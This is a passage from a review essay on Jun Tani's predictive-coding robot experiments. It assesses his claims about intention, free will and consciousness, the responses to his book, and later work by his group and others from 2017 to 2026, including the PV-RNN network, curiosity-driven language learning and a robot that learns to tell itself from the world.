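3. The error travels back and changes the intention so as to reduce the conflict. The 2011 robot did not do this, but a later one built by Murata and colleagues did. It had learned to move its arm left or right with equal probability while predicting the arm of a second robot that did the same. When the two disagreed, the first robot revised its intention and immediately followed the other. It could not correct itself immediately when the researchers used a direct mapping from sensing to movement instead.

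4. The effort of revising the intention makes the person conscious of it. Awareness therefore comes after the intention has begun, which is what Tani means by calling it postdictive. No robot experiment measured this step. Tani writes only that the intention "might become an object of conscious awareness" at this point, and in the CDS Newsletter he calls the whole link to Libet speculation.

The way the network is matched to the brain also changes from one paper to another. In 2011 Namikawa and colleagues compared the chaotic top level with the prefrontal cortex. They compared the middle level, which was not chaotic when the top level was slowest, with the supplementary motor area, the source of Libet's readiness potential. In Tani's four-step version, the chaos is in the supplementary motor area. Either arrangement could be right, but the 2011 measurements support only the first, and only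 by analogy.

The timing is also a problem. When the woman at her desk closes her fingers on air, the error comes after the movement. Libet's volunteers reported the urge before they moved, so an error caused by the movement would come too late to explain their awareness. Tani's second step avoids this by placing the conflict inside the brain, between a new intention and activity already under way. But this conflict differs in kind from the one with the cup and from the disagreement between Murata's two robots. A robot experiment on Libet's case would need to show that an intention can produce a large enough error before the robot moves.

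### Is an unpredictable robot free?

According to Levy (2024), in *Free Will*, philosophers usually use the term to mean the control that people need over their actions in order to deserve blame or praise for them. Chaos alone does not provide this control. The weather is chaotic, for example, and nobody thinks it has free will. The 2011 network makes the same move every time it starts from exactly the same state with the same input, and a disturbance too small to mean anything may determine which move it makes. Genuine randomness would not provide control either. As Liljenström (2025) observes in *Can physics and neuroscience allow for free will?*, neither deterministic laws nor quantum chance appears to allow for free will.

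Some philosophers hold that a person can be free in a deterministic world, so the robot should not be denied free will merely because its network follows fixed rules. In an abstract that Hudson reproduces in a notice for Aalto University, Frank Martela and colleagues offer a more useful test. They require intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. Tani's robots have something like alternatives, because one network can produce either move. They also have some control, because the top level organises the moves and error regression can change an intention that is not working.

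The 2011 robot had no purpose of its own that made one move better than the other. It moved the block left or right because it had learned from someone who did so at random. Namikawa and colleagues compare spontaneous action to jazz, in which players build up a stock of phrases and combine them freely, but they add that improvisers are sensitive to the musical context. A good player chooses a phrase partly because it suits what the band has just played, and this looks more like freedom than unpredictability does.

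White and Tani describe a richer example. Tani held the hands of a robot that had learned several sequences of movement, and he occasionally interfered with what it was doing. Sometimes the robot started a movement he did not expect, which he identified with an expression of free will. When he corrected it, it moved in yet another way. The forces between his hands and the robot's entered the network as an error and altered its internal state, so new movements were more likely when he and the robot were in conflict. In this example, at least, the robot's intentions responded to what was happening. But a faulty controller might also produce unexpected movements when someone pulls on the robot's arms. To count as evidence of control, the new movement would have to serve the robot's aims better than the one it replaced.

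I would call what these experiments explain spontaneity.

### Error, experience and the book's conclusion

Tani's fourth step has to connect reducing an error with feeling something. Much error reduction seems to involve no experience. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature, and people walking over rough ground constantly correct their balance without noticing. In Tani's robots, the "effort" consists of repeated rounds of calculation. Training also consists of such rounds, 5,000 of them in the 2008 experiment, so on a literal reading a robot should be most conscious during training.

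White and Tani accept that reducing error is not enough, because a system that did nothing else would settle into equilibrium, for instance by staying in a dark room where nothing could surprise it. They therefore require a cycle that never settles, in which the agent generates new intentions from memory, acts on them, experiences the outcome and learns from it. This learning changes the memory that produces its next intentions. As in Tani's 1998 account of the self, consciousness appears when expectations break down.

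This rules out the thermostat and specifies much more precisely which systems might be conscious. However, one stage of the cycle is already "conscious experience of the outcome", so the cycle cannot by itself explain how experience arises. Tani's proposal is a structural and functional claim about consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* considers a variety of such claims and concludes that none of them "takes us far" in deciding whether an AI system is conscious.

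In chapter 11, the book's conclusion, Tani discusses the relation between objective science and subjective experience. He argues in the book's abstract that science can address consciousness and free will by understanding the structure of the conflict between intention and perception. White and Tani develop this position in reply to the philosopher John Searle, who held that consciousness exists only from a first-person point of view and that no third-person description can replace it. They agree that imitating conscious behaviour does not prove consciousness, and they do not treat a robot's reports about itself as proof either. They propose letting a robot develop its own expectations through experience and then studying how those expectations fail and recover.

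Researchers can inspect a robot's whole network and follow an intention from its beginning to its revision, which they cannot do in a living brain. This makes robots well suited to the comparison with philosophers' descriptions of experience that Tani proposed in 1998. White and Tani use the term "formal consciousness" for what robots built in this way have, to distinguish it from mere simulation.

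But the recordings are still third-person descriptions. In a person, the comparison connects brain activity with experience, and both are known to exist. Whether a robot has experience is the point in dispute, and a similar structure can settle it only for someone who already believes that the structure is sufficient for experience.

The account of postdiction is easier to test, because people can report when they become aware of an intention. If Tani is right, they should notice an intention more readily when it meets resistance than when everything goes as expected, even if both movements begin the same way.

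## How researchers responded, and what Tani has done since, 2016 to 2026

### Endorsements, a review and a translation

The book came out with endorsements from three well-known researchers, which the bookseller Booktopia reprints. The neuroscientist Karl Friston wrote that the robots "show true intentionality". Giacomo Rizzolatti, one of the discoverers of mirror neurons, recommended the book to both specialists and general readers, and the philosopher Andy Clark called it an "instant classic". Endorsements are meant to sell books, and Friston had already written a short piece with Tani in 2014, according to Tani's *Curriculum Vitae*.

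Booktopia also prints three sentences from a review in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*, without the reviewer's name or a date. This less enthusiastic reviewer liked the breadth of the approach and the use of real robots but found the models "far from biological elegance". The reviewer does not explain in the excerpt what biological elegance would require.

A Japanese translation by Hiroo Yamagata came out in 2022. Jun Tani's lab lists it under a main title that means roughly "Will a Mind Arise in Robots?"

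### The 2017 dialogue

The CDS Newsletter examined the book much more closely. In spring 2017 it printed Tani's summary with six commentaries by ten researchers, followed by his reply. Tani had asked the researchers whether predictive coding is a paradigm shift for robots that learn, whether backpropagation through time is essential, whether development has to proceed in stages, and whether robots could attain free will and consciousness.

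Clark's main addition was that a brain that corrects itself using its prediction errors has to judge which errors to trust. On a foggy day, for example, it should give less weight to sight and more to hearing. Theorists call this precision weighting. Friston argued that recognising the cause of a sensation is almost trivial compared with choosing which sensations to collect. He uses the term active inference for using action and perception together to reduce uncertainty, and he argued that active inference may entail predictive coding but is not entailed by it.

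Tani replied that these comments were "exactly right". His earlier deterministic networks could not carry out active inference in the Bayesian sense, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence, or estimate the precision of their own predictions. This is a large concession, because the experiments from YAMABICO to the 2011 humanoid used networks of that kind. The results still stand, but the robots had no principled way to determine how far to revise an intention when it met a conflict.

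Giovanni Pezzulo and Martin Butz raised a related problem about where new behaviour comes from. In Tani's experiments it came either from chaos or from a teacher's demonstrations, and neither helps a robot decide when to explore and when to use what it already knows. They also observed that the experimenters had fixed the networks' hierarchy in advance, choosing the timescales themselves, and had matched the robots' bodies to their tasks.

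Tani took up several commentators' idea that a robot could explore by seeking out the situations where its prediction error is falling fastest. This would lead it from easy skills to hard ones without a preset schedule. He thought a single weight in his new network might control the balance between exploring and exploiting, but he did not yet know how that weight should change as the robot develops. He partly conceded the criticism of his fixed hierarchy, arguing that development needs innate structure as well as a body and hierarchical inference. He proposed evolving that structure by breeding hundreds of interacting robots over many generations, so that some of it would still be fixed before learning began, but not by an engineer.

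Douglas Blank, James Marshall and Lisa Meeden largely agreed with the book. They considered predictive coding essential and backpropagation through time promising but optional, and expected developmental stages to emerge without anyone imposing them. But they wanted curiosity built in from the start. Ezgi Kayhan and Johan Kwisthout illustrated why with infants learning to walk, who take about 2,400 steps and fall 17 times an hour. If infants only wanted to avoid prediction errors, they would do better to sit still. Kayhan and Kwisthout suggested that infants instead try to make their models of the world as accurate as possible, which gives them a reason to seek out errors.

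Stephane Doncieux argued that because researchers have to publish, they expect a robot to show a certain behaviour within a certain time, and that they choose their measurements accordingly and so find the emergence they were looking for. He said they might miss an unexpected structure in the network because they wouldn't know what to measure. He also denied that prediction was a paradigm shift outside Tani's school, since many robots already used models to predict the effects of their actions.

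Tani does not mention Doncieux in his reply. The 2008 experiment with fast and slow units offers a partial defence. The researchers did look for a hierarchy, but networks whose units all ran at one speed did worse. Looking for a result is harmless as long as the experiment can fail to produce it. This defence does not cover structures that nobody thought to look for, and Doncieux seems to be right about those.

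The dialogue contained little about consciousness. Blank and his co-authors predicted in one clause that robots built on their principles "could one day be conscious". Clark suggested that distinctively human experience may require an agent to figure in its own long-term predictions. This condition is more demanding than a conflict between intention and perception, but he did not compare the two. Friston used "sentient robots" in his title but wrote about inference. Tani returned only to free action, remarking that his new network could mix chaos with random noise, a less strict position than the 2011 argument for chaos. So the commentators agreed with the book about how robots should learn, but this lends little support to its claim about experience.

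### A network that represents its own uncertainty

In 2019 Ahmadi and Tani published a full account of the kind of network that Tani had described in his reply, under the name PV-RNN. Its predecessors held a single number for each internal value. PV-RNN also holds probability distributions, each with a mean and a spread. For each moment it has a prior, which is what it expects its internal state to be, and a posterior, which is its estimate after taking the sensations into account. In simplified form, it learns by minimising

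$$F = w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is what the robot senses, $z$ is the uncertain internal state, $p(z)$ is the prior and $q(z)$ is the posterior. The first term, called complexity, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The second term falls as the predictions become more accurate. The weight $w$, which Tani calls the meta-prior, sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

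Complexity depends on the network's confidence, which is the precision that Clark had asked for. If prior and posterior are both bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$, and their means differ by $d$, the complexity is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. Suppose the network predicts a value of 0 and the sensors indicate 1. Revising the estimate all the way to 1 gives a complexity of 0.5 if the spread is 1, but 50 if the spread is 0.1, so only strong evidence shifts a confident network's estimate.

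The meta-prior, $w$, determines how confident the network becomes during training. When $w$ is large, the network tends to develop deterministic chaos and fails to generalise, while a small $w$ makes it more random. Jun Tani's lab reports that an intermediate value generalised best in Ahmadi and Tani's simulations. Wirkuttis and Tani (2021) then had pairs of robots imitate each other. The robot trained with the looser constraint on complexity came to dominate its partner.

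In the version of the network that Tani described in 2017, the weights had the opposite effects. Putting most weight on accuracy produced deterministic chaos, strong expectations and rote learning, while putting most weight on staying close to the prior made the network random, and errors did little to correct it. Tani suggested that the rote learning might shed light on autism, following an earlier theory that overly strong expectations cause the condition. This hypothesis about people is drawn from the behaviour of a simulation. The meta-prior resolves Clark's objection but leaves Tani's own question open, because somebody still has to choose its value.

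### The self when nothing goes wrong

Tani returned to the subject of the self in a paper for a 2019 Stanford symposium on conscious AI, using predictive coding to address the minimal self and the narrative self. Tani and White continued this work in a 2020 review that reinterpreted the robot experiments in terms of active inference and Friston's free energy principle, the theory that living things act and perceive to keep a quantity like $F$ low.

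The review also fixes a weakness in the 1998 account, in which a robot seemed to lose its self as it got better at its circuit. It adopts the view Tani had moved towards by 2008, that an implicit self is present while predictions succeed and becomes conscious when they fail. This is a clear improvement, since a person absorbed in hammering surely has a self, but the view still relies on the untested link between effort and awareness.

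The narrative self is further off, because it spans a long past and future, while the mechanism corrects only the last few moments of prediction.

Tani has also worked with data from living brains, as Namikawa and colleagues had hoped in 2011. He co-authored a 2025 paper on monitoring consciousness in real time from electrical recordings of monkeys' brains. A successful monitor would show which patterns accompany consciousness, but not necessarily why they do.

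### Forty commands for a robot arm

Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) studied Sugita and Tani's problem of untrained commands on a larger scale in *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*. *Science Robotics* published a version in 2025. A robot arm handled five-centimetre blocks in five colours. It could grasp a block, move it in any of four directions or put it on a green, blue or yellow block. If each action counts as a verb and each colour as a noun, the eight verbs and five nouns make 40 commands.

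Separate networks predicted what the camera would see, how the joints would move and which words went with the action. A PV-RNN joined them, and a parametric bias tied it to the language network. Given a command, the system searched for an internal state that would lead to the goal, and generated the images and joint angles it expected along the way. The researchers trained it on recordings from the real arm, but every test used these predicted movements, so the results measure planning and don't account for slips or collisions when an arm carries out the plan.

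The researchers compared sets of 40, 30, 15 and 9 commands, training the system on roughly 80, 60 or 40 per cent of each. Putting the blocks in new places made little difference, even with the smallest set. Unfamiliar combinations of verb and noun were harder, but error on them fell as the set grew. The system still generalised well on the two larger sets when trained on 60 per cent of the commands, but on no set when trained on 40 per cent. When it failed, it usually performed a sensible action on the wrong block or the wrong action on the right one, so the problem was in combining the words, not in controlling the arm.

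The bias values help to explain this. In the larger sets, the verbs formed nearly the same pattern for every colour, as Sugita and Tani had also found, and untrained commands fit that pattern. In the smaller sets, the pattern differed from colour to colour, so the network had no reliable pattern to extend.

Friston had written in 2017 that big data and deep learning were "heading in the wrong direction", and Tani had doubted that methods needing huge amounts of data could apply directly to developing robots. Friston's remark has proved a poor forecast about engineering. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues concede that recent deep learning models "seem to trivialize" generalisation of this kind. They respond that we can learn little from large language models about how children learn to speak, and that these models have no access to the movements and sensations that go with words. The claim about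 movements and sensations holds for models trained on text alone. The claim about children is a fair reason to go on building small models, but it means judging them by how closely their learning resembles a child's rather than by whether they beat other software.

The experiment did little to address Pezzulo and Butz's objections. People still chose the training movements and designed the system's modules, attention mechanism and two visual working memories. Removing either the attention mechanism or the memories made generalisation much worse. Tani's group had made some attempts to address the fixed hierarchy, including 2018 conference papers on letting a network learn its own timescales, but designers still set the overall architecture of this system.

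### Building in curiosity

In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) trained a simulated robot without demonstrations. The robot looked like a small truck crane with two wheels and a jointed arm, and had a 16-by-16-pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. In each trial it received a command such as "push left red pillar", which combined one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes. It had 30 steps to carry out the command in an arena with two objects.

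The robot's predictive network minimised a quantity like $F$. Its actions minimised a different one,

$$G = -\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q\,\|\,p\bigr] - r - \alpha H,$$

where $r$ is the reward for doing what the command asked, $H$ measures how random the movements are, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The complexity term has changed sign. The predictive network tries to make its revisions small, while the robot acts so as to make them large, which means going where it will learn most. Curiosity of this kind differs from a taste for surprise. A screen of random static is always surprising, but once the robot expects static, watching it changes nothing in its estimates and earns no reward.

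Tinker and colleagues trained ten robots on 60 of the 180 possible commands and tested them on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with full curiosity carried out 85.1 per cent of the untrained commands. Robots without curiosity, which still made random movements and earned rewards, carried out 41 per cent, but they reached 80.8 per cent when the researchers doubled the training. Curiosity roughly halved the training needed, and the researchers rightly conclude that it is helpful but not strictly necessary.

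The size of the vocabulary mattered more. With 48 possible commands instead of 180, and again a third of them used in training, success on untrained commands fell to 29 per cent. Tinker and colleagues contrast this steep effect with the earlier arm study, where success rose only from 57 per cent with nine commands to 71 per cent with 40, even though training covered about 80 per cent of them. They suggest that the number of examples a learner needs may grow with the total number of words across the categories rather than with the much larger number of combinations. If so, this would help explain how children generalise from so few examples.

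The experiment does not yet show this. The researchers always trained on a third of the commands, so the number of training commands grew with the number of combinations, from 16 in the smallest set to 60 in the largest. Each verb appeared in about four training commands in the smallest set and ten in the largest. A better test would enlarge the vocabulary while keeping the number of examples per word the same. Tinker and colleagues themselves call for larger experiments.

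In another test they swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant going near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again. Children do something similar when they say "went", switch to "goed" after learning the rule for past tenses, and later return to "went". In one robot whose network the researchers examined, the network represented each swapped command alongside others with the same verb midway through training, but by the end it had grouped them by their new meanings. Clark had predicted in 2017 that networks like Tani's would reorganise their knowledge in this way, a process psychologists call representational redescription. However, the robots' final success rates on the exceptions ranged from 5 to 90 per cent.

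The researchers expected simple actions to emerge before complex ones. This prediction largely failed, which is relevant to Doncieux's complaint. Pushing sideways did emerge late, but touching the top of an object took no longer to emerge than watching it.

This is the fullest answer so far to the commentators who asked for curiosity and for active choice of data. The robot still needs a tutor to issue commands, reward success and name any goal it happens to achieve. It also learns slowly. Like a child, it heard few of the sentences it came to understand, but it needed tens of thousands of rounds of practice to make use of them.

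### The infant robot of 2026

Other researchers have studied how a robot could tell itself from the world. Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*, laid a simulated humanoid on its back beneath a rotating ring of coloured boxes, like a baby under a mobile. The robot moved its hands at random. One layer of its network learned which parts of the camera image varied with the robot's joint signals, and assigned these to the self and the rest to the world. A second layer then learned to predict how the body would move and look. It classified close to 90 per cent of the pixels correctly even when predicting 100 steps ahead.

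The researchers first switched off the part of the network that represented the world, so the robot had to make sense of its body before anything else. Without this stage, the network classified nearly the whole scene, including the robot's arms, as "world". It also failed to separate self from world when trained without the joint signals. *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a study of much simpler networks, likewise lists feedback from the body among the conditions for separating self-caused changes from others. In the humanoid study, though, the researchers had decided beforehand that joint signals belonged to the self, so the robot learned only how far that self extended into the image.

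The study also bears on Tani's argument that a robot's mind should be one differentiable system that learns as a whole. Manneschi and colleagues tried this by letting errors flow back through both layers at once. The robot became more accurate, but their staged method needed about 98 per cent fewer arithmetic operations.

They describe Tani's 1998 experiment as a pioneering study of the robot self, and they follow Tani and White in treating successful prediction as the basis of an implicit sense of agency. They discuss the idea that breakdown brings the self into consciousness only in their plans for later work. A later version of the robot might monitor whether its lower layers were achieving what it intended, and so begin to represent itself as something that can fail.
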